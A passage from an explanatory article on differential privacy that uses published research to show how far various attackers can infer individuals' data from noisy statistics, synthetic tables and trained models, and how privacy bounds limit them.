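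Suppose the hospital adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its count of patients with a disease. The informed adversary knows that the true count is 101 if the target has the disease and 100 if not. She guesses that the target has the disease when the published count is above 101.64. She raises a false alarm 5% of the time if the target is healthy, and misses the disease 74% of the time if the target has it. No other test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses the disease less often.

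The trade-off curve f gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate α, so here f(5%) = 74%. A mechanism satisfies f-DP if no two neighbouring datasets are easier to tell apart than f allows. With perfect privacy, f(α) would be 1 − α, because the attacker could do no better than raising the alarm at random.

Kulynych and colleagues use the curve to limit what an informed adversary can achieve:

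success ≤ 1 − f(p).

The proof resembles the one for singling out. If the hospital replaced the target's record with a fixed placeholder, the attacker's guess would be right with probability at most p. If that probability is α for a particular target, putting the real record back can raise it to at most 1 − f(α). Because 1 − f is concave, the average over all possible targets is at most 1 − f(p). The same limit applies to attribute inference, reconstruction and singling out the unknown record.

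For the hospital's Gaussian count, the curve gives a limit on the attacker's success of 9% for 100 equally likely diagnoses (p = 1%) and 63% for four (p = 25%). The same noise can be described by a single pair, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε of about 4.4, but an analyst who had only this pair would get limits of about 45% and 96%. The curve can also give a higher limit than the formula based on odds. When δ = 0, ε = 1 and p = 25%, the curve gives 68% and the formula gives 47.5%.

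### How much could the 2020 census reveal?

Kulynych and colleagues applied their limit to the state-level data from the 2020 census, which had ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They calculated the largest possible gain over all baselines, where gain is the attacker's success minus her baseline. A standard conversion from ε and δ allowed a gain of more than 99 percentage points. A tighter older method, based on Rényi differential privacy (another measure of privacy loss), allowed 73 points, and their own limit allowed 52.

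A worst-case gain of 52 points is still large. If the census curve has roughly the shape that Gaussian noise produces, an attacker who could guess correctly 24% of the time before the release might be right 76% of the time after it. The figure also covers only one of eight geographic levels, which run from the whole country down to the census block. An attacker can combine the levels, so the worst case for the whole release must be at least as bad.

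They also give a far more reassuring figure, putting the possible gain in accuracy below 0.001 percentage points for an attacker who wants to know whether somebody has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But an attacker who always guesses "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, so even a release that printed everybody's diagnosis could improve accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

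On a Gaussian curve that matches the 52-point figure, their general limit is almost exactly 0.01 points, ten times the published figure. They also prove a tighter limit for yes-or-no attributes, which is far below 0.001 points. So the published figure is probably correct, but it is a very poor measure of how well the release protects people who have the disease.

For example, with ε = 9 and δ = 0, a release can multiply an attacker's odds by about 8,100, so her estimate that a sick person has the disease could rise from 0.01% to 45%. She would still guess "healthy", so her accuracy wouldn't improve, but an employer or insurer would care very much about the change.

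The census curve is less alarming. An attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate could flag at most about 18% of people with the disease. In a population of a million, she would flag 18 of the 100 sick people and about 10,000 healthy ones, so a flagged person would have only a 0.18% chance of being sick. Known attributes would again help a lot. If she knew that the target took a drug used mainly for this disease, and so put the chance of disease at 50% before the release, her guess afterwards could be right up to 76% of the time.

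### Choosing the noise from the risk

A designer can also use these limits in reverse, by choosing an acceptable risk and then calculating how much noise it requires. Kulynych and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained with DP-SGD to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They allowed a worst-case gain of 15 points. The older calculation required so much noise that the model was right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Theirs required about 20% less noise, and accuracy rose to 70%.

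The training method was the same in both cases. The less noisy model also met the 15-point target, but the older calculation was too crude to show it. The benefit depends on the task. For an image classifier with a target of 25 points, accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%. In a simulated query system, an analyst could ask 15 questions instead of 5 before an attacker with a baseline of 10% could gain more than 20 points.

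Unlike the two training examples, the query example depends on a particular baseline, so someone has to decide what the attacker is assumed to know. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker guessing a patient's HIV status. A "marketer", who has no specific target, would guess from how common HIV is in the population. A "journalist" would first look up the target's demographic details and guess from those. Kulynych and colleagues leave open how to estimate these baselines in practice.

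They also warn that a publisher could make a release look safer by assuming an unrealistically low baseline. Assuming too high a baseline can have the same effect. On the Gaussian curve for the census, the largest possible gain is 17 percentage points at a baseline of 1%, 52 at 24% and about 10 at 90%.

### An attacker who knows the label

Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy*, tested an attacker who knows something about the target. They ran DP-SGD for 100 steps on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attacker knew 999 of the images, had a shortlist of eight candidates for the last one, and could see the noisy gradients from every step. She subtracted the contributions of the images she knew and chose the candidate whose gradients best matched the remainder.

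When the attacker knew nothing else, her success stayed within the older limit of 1 − f(1/8). When Guerra-Balboa and colleagues told her which digit the missing image showed, her success exceeded that limit. The same happened with pictures of clothing, and when they gave her the complete image and she only had to work out whether it was in the training data.

They conclude that the older limits don't hold for attackers who know something about a specific target. But their baseline of 1/8 is the chance of a correct guess for somebody who doesn't know the digit. If the eight candidates were a random sample from ten equally common digits, they would show 5.7 different digits on average. An attacker who knew the digit could then ignore the training output, choose any candidate showing that digit, and be right about 71% of the time (5.7/8).

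The older limits do hold if the baseline includes the known attributes. When the target shows a 3, the attacker's prior contains only candidates that show a 3, and the proof works for any prior. The same is true of every other digit. Averaging over the digits gives a limit of 1 − f(p), where p is the average success of the attacker's best guess when she knows the digit.

This repair already appears in earlier work. Balle and colleagues allow the attacker side knowledge about the target, and Hayes and colleagues assume that she has already used it to shorten her list of candidates. Guo and colleagues divide each record into known and unknown attributes, and define the baseline using the probability of the unknown part given the known part. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues are right that a single prior for all targets isn't enough, but the mathematics allows the prior to vary by target.

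The baseline is easy to get wrong in practice, however. Guo and colleagues applied their method to the warfarin data, with an attacker who knew everything about a patient except one gene. Their definition calls for a baseline that accounts for the patient's other attributes, but they used the share of patients with the most common version of the gene, which is 37%. The regression that Fredrikson and colleagues trained to predict this gene directly was right about 63% of the time.

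At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the formula limits an attacker with a baseline of 37% to a success rate of 61%. But an attacker using the regression would succeed 63% of the time without seeing the release. With 63% as the baseline, the limit is 82%.

The repair therefore depends on an estimate of what attackers know and how well it predicts the rest of the record. If the estimate is too low, the real risk can be higher than the calculated limit. The repair also doesn't help with membership inference, where the attacker already has the whole record. She can "reconstruct" it perfectly without the release, so her baseline is 100% and the limit rules nothing out.

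### Reconstruction advantage

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need this estimate, which they call reconstruction advantage. It compares the same attack on the same target in two situations:

Pr[guess is close enough | target's record in the data] − Pr[guess is close enough | a random person's record in its place].

The attribute advantage from the warfarin example is a special case of the new measure, which also covers membership and approximate reconstruction. The attacker may know anything about the target, but she has the same knowledge in both situations, so a guess that relies only on this knowledge adds nothing to the difference.

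They prove that the advantage can't exceed

(1 − κ) · (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1),

where κ is the probability that two people chosen at random have identical records. The reasoning is short. For a given target, the attacker's guess is a postprocessing of the mechanism's output. Whether the guess is close enough is therefore an event whose probability differential privacy controls, and the fraction is the most that this probability can differ between two neighbouring datasets. At ε = 1 and δ = 0 the fraction is 46 percentage points. This is the difference between the 73% and 27% chances of a "yes" in the tax survey. At ε = 10 it is 99.99 points, so the limit is useless there unless more is known about the mechanism.

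In the MNIST experiment, this limit held in all three settings and was close to the measured advantage when the attacker knew the digit or the complete image.

They also tested an imputation attack that inferred people's race or ethnicity without using the release. Its success rate was 81% on one dataset and 73% on another, which would look like a serious leak if judged alone, but its reconstruction advantage was zero. A comparison with the repaired baseline would also show no gain, provided the baseline's predictor was at least as good as the attack's.

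Reconstruction advantage also works better for the rare disease, with one adjustment. Suppose the attacker knows everything about the target except whether they have the disease. Two random people almost always have the same status, so 1 − κ is 0.02%, and the advantage is tiny however much the release reveals. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues suggest dividing the advantage by 1 − κ. For a yes-or-no attribute, the result is the share of sick people the attacker flags minus the share of healthy people she flags. On the Gaussian curve for the census, this difference can be as high as 52 percentage points.

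The adjusted figure can mislead in the other direction. To reach 52 points, the attacker would have to flag 76% of the sick and 24% of the healthy. Because the disease is so rare, more than 99.9% of the people she flagged would be healthy. The figure measures how strongly the release depends on a person's record, but not how confident the attacker can be about that person, which also depends on what she believed beforehand.

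Like the gain, the advantage can guide the choice of noise. Suppose a designer runs DP-SGD for 100 steps, using all the data at each step, and wants to keep the advantage below 10 points for a shortlist of ten equally likely records. If the attacker knows nothing about the target beyond the shortlist, a noise multiplier of 22 is enough. If the attacker might know anything else about the target, the general limit requires a multiplier of about 36, which is about 60% more noise.

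The extra noise isn't always necessary, because some mechanisms reveal much less than their ε allows. In optimal unary encoding, a form of local DP, each person sends a yes-or-no answer for each possible category, and the answer for their true category is "yes" only half the time. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that the advantage against this mechanism cannot exceed 50 points, however large ε is and whatever the attacker knows about the target.

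## What if the attacker knows some attributes of every record?

Landlords, employers and data brokers often know a few facts about everybody in a dataset. A broker might know the age, district and smoking habits of every patient in a hospital, but none of their diagnoses. She knows much less than the informed adversary, who has every record in full except the target's, but she may want to learn everyone's diagnosis instead of one person's. Without differential privacy, her knowledge is dangerous because she can use it to turn ordinary statistics into equations in which the diagnoses are the unknowns.

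### From known columns to equations

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) models a database as a string of n secret bits, one per person. An attacker picks sets of people and asks how many in each set have a 1. If a curator answers enough questions about random sets, and every answer is off by much less than √n, the attacker can work out nearly all the bits.

For 10,000 people, √n is 100. If half of them have a 1, the sampling error in the total has a standard deviation of 50. So a curator who keeps the noise small compared with the sampling error, as most statisticians would like, reveals nearly all the data once she has answered enough questions. Dwork and Nissim explain in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that the curator needs so much noise that the database becomes almost useless, unless the number of questions stays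 well below the number of records.

Dinur and Nissim's attacker chooses exactly who is in each set. Nobody can choose the sets in a published table, but known columns are a good substitute. If the broker knows where everyone lives and who smokes, she can name every smoker in the North district, and the number of them with diabetes is a sum of secret entries. The attacker on the invented clinic used sums like this to work out all four diagnoses from four counts.

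Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, show that many statistics that don't look like sums produce such equations too. Suppose the clinic publishes a single number, the slope of a line through the origin that predicts diabetes (1 or 0) from age. The standard formula is

slope = (sum of age × diabetes) / (sum of age²).

The clinic reports a slope of 0.0094. The attacker knows that Ana is 34, Ben 52, Chloe 58 and Dev 67, so she can calculate that the squares of their ages add up to 11,713. Multiplying this by the slope gives about 110, which must be the total age of the patients with diabetes. Only Ben's and Chloe's ages add up to anything close to that, so the rounded slope reveals that they have diabetes and that Ana and Dev don't.

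The error rates of simple prediction rules can be just as revealing. Suppose the clinic tests four rules on its patients:

| Rule | Wrong for | Equation for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has diabetes | 2 of 4 | a + b + c + d = 2 |
| Smokers have it, others don't | 2 of 4 | a + c = b + d |
| North patients have it, South patients don't | 2 of 4 | a + b = c + d |
| Over-50s have it, others don't | 1 of 4 | b + c + d − a = 2 |

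Here a, b, c and d are the diabetes entries of Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. A rule makes a errors on Ana if it predicts that she is healthy, and 1 − a if it predicts that she has diabetes. Subtracting the last equation from the first gives 2a = 0, so Ana is healthy. The third equation then shows that Ben has diabetes, the second that Chloe does, and the first that Dev doesn't. The four error rates together reveal the whole column, even though three of the rules are no better than a coin toss.

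The same trick works for any secret that is either 0 or 1. Suppose person i, with secret s_i, contributes g_i(s_i) to some sum, and the attacker knows the function g_i. Then

g_i(s_i) = g_i(0) + s_i · (g_i(1) − g_i(0)),

which is linear in s_i. This even covers logistic regression, which has no simple formula for its coefficients. At the best fit, the gradient of the total error is zero, and this gradient is a sum over people.

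When there are thousands of people and the statistics are noisy, the attacker finds the entries that best fit all the equations and rounds each one to 0 or 1. If the equations are varied enough, the number of people she gets wrong is at most a constant times the square of the largest error in the published numbers. This limit doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, so the same noise protects a smaller share of the people in a larger dataset. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues also analyse a slower method that usually works even if a small fraction of the published numbers are wildly wrong.

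The attacker needs roughly as many equations as there are people, or more. A few dozen attributes can supply thousands of equations, because they can be combined in many ways. With 41 known yes-or-no attributes, there are 10,660 ways to choose three, so a set of tables that compares each combination with the diagnosis gives more than 10,000 equations.

The formal results are less general than the examples suggest. They need more attributes than this by an unspecified constant factor, and they assume that the known attributes are random and independent, which ages and districts are not. The result for regressions on one attribute at a time needs at least twice as many known attributes as people, which is realistic for genetic data but not for most customer files.

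### Why differential privacy still holds

Differential privacy stops this attack by making the equations too noisy. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients publishes 10,000 such counts with a total budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Replacing one patient could change every count by 1, so the hospital has to add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 420 to each. The attack starts to fail at √n, which is only 100 here. A count of 5,000 is still useful with this much noise, but a count of 50 is not.

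The guarantee doesn't depend on the attack used, and it covers an attacker who knows every other record in full. The broker has to consider many ways of filling in the other 9,999 diagnoses. The limit of e^ε holds for each way, so it also holds for her average over all of them, provided she thinks the target's diagnosis is unrelated to the others.

Knowing some attributes of everyone therefore does not make the worst case any worse. But it improves the attacker's guesses before the release, which can matter a great deal when she is guessing about thousands of people.

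### How many people can she guess correctly?

Swanberg and colleagues extend the limit for a single record to attacks on many people. Their attacker has beliefs about each of n targets, which take into account whatever attributes she knows, and treats the unknown parts of their records as independent. She sees the release and makes a guess about each person. Let p_i be the probability, according to her earlier beliefs, that her guess about person i is right. If the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, then for every output and every number v,

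Pr[at least v guesses are right | output] ≤ Pr[S₁ + … + S_n ≥ v],

where the S_i are independent coin flips, each of which comes up 1 with probability

β_i = e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p_i).

This β_i is the limit for a single record. The proof takes the targets one at a time. Even if the attacker knew the true secrets of the first i − 1 people, her guess about the next one would be right with probability at most β_i. The number of correct guesses therefore can't tend to be higher than the number of coin flips that come up 1. The theorem also covers approximate guesses, as long as the total score is the number of people whose secrets she guessed closely enough.

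For 10,000 people, the theorem gives these limits on the average number of correct guesses:

| What she has to guess about each person | No release | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2 equally likely values | 5,000 | 5,250 | 7,310 | 9,930 |
| One of 100 equally likely diagnoses | 100 | 110 | 267 | 6,000 |
| One of 4 diagnoses, if she knows age and postcode | 2,500 | 2,690 | 4,750 | 9,800 |

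An attacker is unlikely to exceed these numbers by much through luck. For the evenly split secret at ε = 1, the chance of more than 7,450 correct guesses is below one in 1,000.

As with a single record, knowing the age and postcode in every record raises both the attacker's baseline and the amount that a release with ε = 1 can add to it. At ε = 5, the limits allow her to learn most of the diagnoses even if she knows no attributes.

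When δ is above zero, the attacker may guess correctly for up to nδ more people on average, where n is the number of people in the dataset. With n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.01 people. The "lottery" mechanism, which publishes each row with probability δ, exposes exactly nδ people on average.

### What independence requires

The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent given what the attacker already knows. This assumption can fail even if no two people in the data are related. Suppose 10,000 voters live in two districts of equal size, North and South. The attacker knows where everyone lives. She is sure that one district votes 90% for party A and the other 90% for party B, but has no idea which is which. She therefore gives each voter a 50% chance of supporting party A.

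An agency now publishes the number of party A voters in the North, with ε = 1. The true count is about 4,500 or about 500, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 can't hide which it is. She can now guess about 9,000 votes correctly, well above the limit of 7,310.

Differential privacy still holds here, because the attacker would have learned which party each district prefers even without any particular voter's record. But she did not see the votes as independent, because each one was evidence about the others. For an attacker who already knew the pattern, the baseline would be 9,000 and the limit about 9,610, and the count itself would add almost nothing.

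An analyst using the theorem should therefore calculate the baseline for an attacker who already knows the general patterns in the population. Otherwise the limit may be too low. Only limits like this one require independence, although Swanberg and colleagues call it a fundamental modelling requirement for differential privacy itself.

### Two releases with the same ε

Randomised response reaches the limit of 7,310. In the tax survey at ε = 1, each respondent gives the true answer with probability 0.73. If evaders and honest taxpayers are equally common, an attacker who believes every answer will be correct for 7,310 of 10,000 people on average. Swanberg and colleagues prove that a version with more than two answers also reaches its limit, as long as no answer is more than e^ε times as common as another.

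The limit can be far too high if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose only 10% of people evade tax. Even after a "yes", the chance that the respondent is an evader is only 23%, so the attacker's best guess is always "honest". She would be right about 9,000 people with or without the survey, while the theorem's limit is 9,610.

A single noisy count reveals much less about the group, because one number contains little information about 10,000 separate secrets. Suppose a curator publishes a count, with ε = 1, of how many of the 10,000 people have a secret attribute that each person is equally likely to have or lack. An attacker who knows nobody's secret can only use the count to see which value is slightly more common, then guess that value for everyone. The true count is typically about 40 away from 5,000, so she will guess correctly for about 5,040 people on average.

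The same count is much more useful to an attacker who knows 9,999 of the secrets. She can guess the last one correctly about 70% of the time, close to the limit of 73%. So ε is a good guide to what the best-informed attacker could learn about one person from either release, but not to how many secrets a less informed attacker could recover.

### Should we add less noise if attackers know less?

Governments publish exact election results, and few people see this as a breach of privacy. Nobody knows all the votes but one, but an exact count still doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any useful ε and δ, because somebody who did know them could work out the remaining vote.

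*Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues, 2019) measures how much protection an attacker's uncertainty about the data provides. In its example, more than 10 million people vote in a referendum, and no attacker knows more than 99% of the votes. The remaining votes, at least 100,000, act as noise. If, to the attacker, each of these has at least a 10% chance of going either way, they give the total a standard deviation of at least about 95, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at ε = 1.

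To prove a guarantee, Desfontaines and colleagues treat each unknown vote as a randomised response. If the probability of a "yes" lies between λ and 1 − λ, we can imagine that a fair coin decides the vote with probability 2λ, and the voter's own preference decides it otherwise. The total doesn't show which votes came from coins. For n independent unknown votes, they prove a guarantee with

ε = √(14 ln(1/δ) / (λ(n − 1))),

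provided that this is at most 1 and n is reasonably large. With 100,000 unknown votes, λ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, ε is about 0.17. This is a stronger guarantee than many systems get from deliberate noise.

Known attributes weaken the privacy guarantee. If the attacker can predict some votes with 99% accuracy from age and district, λ falls to 0.01 and ε rises to about 0.54. The formula sets λ for everyone based on the voter whose unknown vote is easiest to predict, so it can overstate ε when only a few votes are easy to predict.

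The guarantees for several releases also don't add up in the usual way. Suppose officials publish the number of "yes" votes and the number of "yes" votes from everyone except one man. Either total alone would protect him, but subtracting one from the other reveals his vote, just as the two professors' articles revealed John's family income. The attacker's uncertainty about the other votes is the same in both totals, so it cancels out, whereas deliberate noise would differ between them and wouldn't cancel. Desfontaines and colleagues show how to handle several releases in special cases, such as when each new count includes enough new people.

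An attacker can also learn more if she can influence the data. Suppose 1,000 people vote, each has a one in 10 million chance of voting "yes", and officials publish the count only if it is above 100. A passive attacker who knows 100 of the votes will almost certainly see no count, however her target votes. An active attacker casts those 100 votes herself, all "yes". If officials then publish a count of 101, the odds that her target voted "yes" rise by a factor of about 11,000. She would still think it unlikely that he did, because any of the other 900 voters could have cast the extra "yes", but she would be almost certain if she already had good reason to suspect him.

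For an ordinary count, an attacker who can choose some of the records learns no more than one who only knows them. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* gives the example of an attacker who knows 1,000 of 2,000 votes. Whether she chose those votes or only saw them, she can subtract them from the total, and her uncertainty about the rest is the same. The distinction does matter for rules such as thresholds, especially in online services, where anybody can create fake accounts, and less in clinical studies, where patients are harder to fake.

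Some earlier definitions of privacy against attackers with partial knowledge can fail when records are related. Under these definitions, a mechanism is private if someone without the target's record could imitate its output. Desfontaines and colleagues imagine a database in which every record appears twice. Publishing the whole database would count as perfectly private, because anyone could fill in a missing record from its copy. They recommend using such definitions only when the attacker's knowledge is independent of the secret, which ensures that an attacker who knows more is never treated as weaker.

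The case for less noise is convincing for a single national vote count. It is much weaker for a hospital that publishes hundreds of tables about the same patients, because the hospital would have to know what every attacker knows now and will learn later. Swanberg and colleagues give a similar warning about their own limits, which can make a large ε look safe when secrets are hard to guess. These limits depend on assumptions that may not hold, so they aren't a general reason to weaken protection.

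### Protecting only the unknown columns

If an attacker already knows some columns, a designer might prefer to use the whole privacy budget on the others. Label DP does this when only the label, the value a model learns to predict, is secret. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) generalises this to feature DP, which can protect any chosen part of a record.

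In feature DP, the designer chooses a function Ψ that extracts the public part of a record x. Ψ(x) could be the age and district columns of a table, or everything except the number plate in a photograph of a car. Feature DP requires the inequality from ordinary differential privacy only for pairs of datasets that differ in one record, x in one and x′ in the other, where Ψ(x) = Ψ(x′). The release may reveal the public part completely.

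Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that an attacker who already knows the public part of every record faces the same limit on guessing the rest as under ordinary differential privacy. The attacker's chance of success is at most 1 − f(p), where f is the trade-off curve and p is the baseline chance of guessing correctly given the public part.

Treating the known attributes as public allows training to use less noise. Mahloujifar and colleagues split the training loss into a part that depends only on public features and a remainder. They limit the size of the remainder's gradient and add noise to it, but leave the public part's gradient unchanged. In logistic regression with secret labels, this reduces the maximum size of the gradient that needs protection from √2 to 1, so the noise variance can be halved.

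DP-SGD normally gets some of its privacy from the fact that nobody knows which examples it used at each step. If the public part of the gradient has no noise, it can reveal which ones were used. Their method therefore draws two separate batches at each step, one for the public part and one for the private part. Its error bound improves with more data, unlike that of an earlier label DP method, which couldn't benefit from random batches.

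How much this helps depends on what the public features contain. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of animal faces with ε = 8, and treated a blurred copy of each photograph as public. FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images, fell from 286.7 with ordinary differential privacy to 101.9 with feature DP. The gain was smaller on Criteo, an advertising dataset where the private columns alone gave 74% accuracy and all the columns together gave 75%.

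Feature DP doesn't hide whether a record was in the training data, and the public part of a record may identify somebody. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of the Batmobile, whose owner is obvious without the number plate. Private information also loses its protection if it is mistakenly treated as public, as when software fails to detect a number plate and leaves it in the public image. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose the public features in their experiments only to test the method, and they don't recommend copying them.

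A hospital could satisfy label DP with ε = 1 by publishing every patient's name, age and postcode exactly, and applying randomised response to the diagnosis. A broker who already had the other columns would learn no more about the diagnoses than ordinary differential privacy allows at the same ε. But everybody else would learn who the patients are, which is itself a serious breach at an HIV clinic.

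Strangers could also guess the diagnoses more accurately, because the hospital would have given them each patient's age and postcode. In the example with 100 diagnoses, this raises the limit on a stranger's success rate from 2.7% to 47.5%.

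## How much have attacks recovered from differentially private data and models?

Attacks on differentially private synthetic data and trained models have so far recovered much less than the theorems allow. The broadest test, *Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026), covers 14 attacks, five datasets and 13 ways of turning a private table into a publishable one. Six of the 13 satisfy differential privacy, and Golob and colleagues ran those with privacy budgets from ε = 0.1 to ε = 1,000.

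The same team won the 2025 Collaborative Research Cycle, a NIST programme in which some teams protect data and others try to recover it. The competition used one dataset, and the study adds four more, including a health survey on diabetes and a survey of business owners.

### Guessing the hidden columns of a synthetic table

The attacker has the published table and between 3 and 16 attributes of every person in the original data, and tries to infer the rest. She doesn't see the original rows or the inner workings of the software. She attacks every training record separately, which makes her weaker than the broker who turned known columns into equations about all the patients at once.

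In most of the attacks, the attacker trains a model on the synthetic table to predict a hidden column, such as occupation, from the columns she knows, and then applies it to real people. The strongest attack, CoBP-RA, also uses its predictions for some hidden columns to correct those for others. If she is unsure of someone's occupation but confident about their income, she looks at similar synthetic rows to see which occupations usually go with that income.

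Golob and colleagues give more points for correctly guessing rare values. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people have diabetes. A correct guess of "diabetes" earns 10 points and a correct guess of "healthy" earns about 1.1, so each group is worth 10,000 points in total. The score is therefore the attacker's accuracy within each group, averaged over the groups. An attacker who always guesses "healthy" is correct for 90% of people but gets only 50% of the points. This scoring reduces the reward for always guessing the most common value, but an attacker who knows how attributes go together in the population still earns a lot of points.

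The main experiment used 10,000 records from Adult, a standard dataset of US incomes from the 1994 census. The attacker knew each person's age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status, and had to guess nine other columns. The table gives the attacker's average score with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

| What the attacker sees | Average score |
|---|---|
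| Nothing (always guess the most common value) | 10.5% |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | 16.0% |
| MST, ε = 1 | 22.1% |
| MST, ε = 10 | 24.1% |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 25.4% |
| Rank swapping | 25.7% |
| Synthpop | 28.8% |
| TabDDPM | 38.9% |
| Cell suppression | 52.3% |

MST, a differentially private generator, adds noise to counts for selected combinations of columns and then produces rows that fit the noisy counts. The other methods are not differentially private. Synthpop and TabDDPM generate artificial rows, and TabDDPM does so with a diffusion model, a type of model also used to generate images. Rank swapping exchanges values between records. Cell suppression removes people with rare combinations of attributes and publishes everyone else's real row, so the attacker can often look people up.

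The choice of attack mattered much less than the choice of release. Over all the releases, CoBP-RA averaged 28.2% and the plain random forest averaged 26.5%.

The averages also mix very different columns. One hidden column is a numerical code for education, which the attacker already knew in words. She scored 90% on it in the TabDDPM release, which accounts for about 10 of the 38.9 points. Another is a survey weight with 8,477 values, on which she scored 0.9%. She scored 77.9% on income, which has two values in this dataset.

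### The levelling off near ε = 10

For all six differentially private generators, the attacker's score rose until ε reached about 10 and then changed little. On Adult, increasing ε from 0.1 to 10 raised the score by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the generator. Increasing it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by −0.9 to +3.4 points, and for three of the six generators the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

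Golob and colleagues attribute this to limits on what the generators can represent. MST, for instance, describes a table by a limited set of counts. Once the noise in those counts is small, a larger budget can't add detail missing from the counts. The effect is strongest on the diabetes survey, where most columns are yes-or-no answers. One attack scored 42.2% at the start of the MST range and 44.2% at the end. Always guessing the most common answer scored 42.5%.

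The levelling off doesn't make ε = 1,000 a safe choice. With randomised response at that budget, everyone would effectively always give their true answer. The low scores come from the design of these six generators, and Golob and colleagues warn that they haven't tested generators based on DP-SGD or on language models.

### Memorised records and population patterns

Golob and colleagues tested how much of the attacker's success depends on the targets' own records by running the same attacks on people from the same population whose records the generator had never used. The warfarin study made the same kind of comparison with held-out patients. Golob and colleagues used 1,000 Adult records, and the attacker knew everything except income. The scores are averages over three attacks.

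| Release | People in the data | Held-out people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8% | 72.8% | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4% | 72.9% | 13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4% | 68.3% | 13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7% | 72.1% | 1.6 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.2 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 62.6% | 61.6% | 1.0 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9% | 58.9% | 1.0 |

Synthpop and TabDDPM reveal about the same amount about people outside their training data, but TabDDPM reveals much more than Synthpop about the people in it. The gap between what TabDDPM reveals about these two groups is as large as the gap for rank swapping, even though TabDDPM generates fully synthetic records and rank swapping publishes altered versions of real ones.

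For the differentially private generators, the gap was at most 2.1 points at every budget tested, and none of the gaps was clearly above zero. Between ε = 1 and ε = 10, the attacker's score on people in the MST data rose by 7.7 points, but her score on strangers also rose, by 6.9. Nearly all of the increase came from the generator learning the population better. The curve that levels off at ε = 10 therefore mostly measures how useful the synthetic data are and is a poor guide to how much they leak about the people in them.

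One generator without differential privacy had a gap of 2.3 points that was also indistinguishable from zero, so the test could miss a leak of that size. It could also miss a serious leak about a few people, because completely exposing ten of the 1,000 records would raise the average score by less than one point.

Golob and colleagues compared the attacker's scores on the 10% of records with the most unusual known attributes and on the other 90%. For TabDDPM, the attacker scored 3.4 times as high on the unusual records. For MST, the scores on the two groups were about the same at ε = 1, and the attacker scored 1.3 times as high on the unusual records at ε = 1,000. The average score for TabDDPM understates the risk to Native Americans in the dataset, because the attacker scored seven times as high on them as on white people.

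### Which attributes the attacker knows

Golob and colleagues conclude that an attacker's success depends more on which attributes they know than on how many. On the Adult dataset, an attacker who knew six attributes, including employment and working hours, scored 27.8%, while one who knew six demographic attributes scored 24.2% on the same hidden columns. In a similar comparison, going from six known attributes to ten added only 2.7 points.

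However, knowing six attributes instead of three added 15.5 points, so the number of known attributes clearly matters while the attacker still lacks the most informative facts. Part of this gain is probably trivial, because she did barely better than random guessing with three attributes, and the larger set includes education, which reveals the numerical education code.

The most useful known attributes also differ between datasets. On the diabetes survey, ten demographic attributes helped the attacker more than ten behavioural ones (33.6% against 29.6%), the reverse of the result on Adult. Going from 4 known attributes to 16 added only 1.6 points on that survey. On the business survey, with 123 hidden columns, the attacker beat guessing by 6 points on average, but by 9 to 12 points on whether firms offered benefits such as health insurance, because a firm's size and sector predict this well.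 A publisher who tests a release against the wrong set of known attributes could therefore badly misjudge the risk.

### Random forests without differential privacy

Publishing a trained model may reveal more than publishing synthetic rows, because the model can contain exact counts of its training records. A decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 50 and whether they smoke. Each path ends at a leaf, where standard software stores the number of training records of each class that reached it. Each tree in a random forest uses different questions.

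*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) treated these counts as constraints on the training data. The attacker asks a solver to fill in a blank table so that every record follows a path through every tree and all the counts match. This is the same approach as the equations for the four clinic patients, but with a hundred trees instead of four counts.

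They trained forests on 100 records at a time from three datasets: Adult, credit card customers in Taiwan, and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal offenders in Florida. When every tree used every record once, the solver rebuilt the training data from the deepest forests without error. It did the same for 1,500 COMPAS records in about two hours.

Most software uses bagging, which trains each tree on a random sample of the records in which some appear several times and others not at all. Bagging makes reconstruction harder because the attacker doesn't know how often each tree used each record, but the attack still recovered about 90% to 95% of the data.

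Ferry and colleagues then gave the attacker some attributes of every training record, from none to all but one. The more attributes she knew, the fewer mistakes she made in reconstructing the rest. In further runs, they gave her some complete records instead, which hardly helped her reconstruct the others, though they report no figures for this. They suggest that bagging gives each row weak differential privacy but doesn't protect the columns. Complete records help less here because she can't subtract them from the counts without knowing how often each tree used them.

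In this experiment, knowing a little about everyone helped the attacker more than knowing everything about some people. Testing only against the informed adversary could therefore miss the more practical attack.

### Random forests with differential privacy

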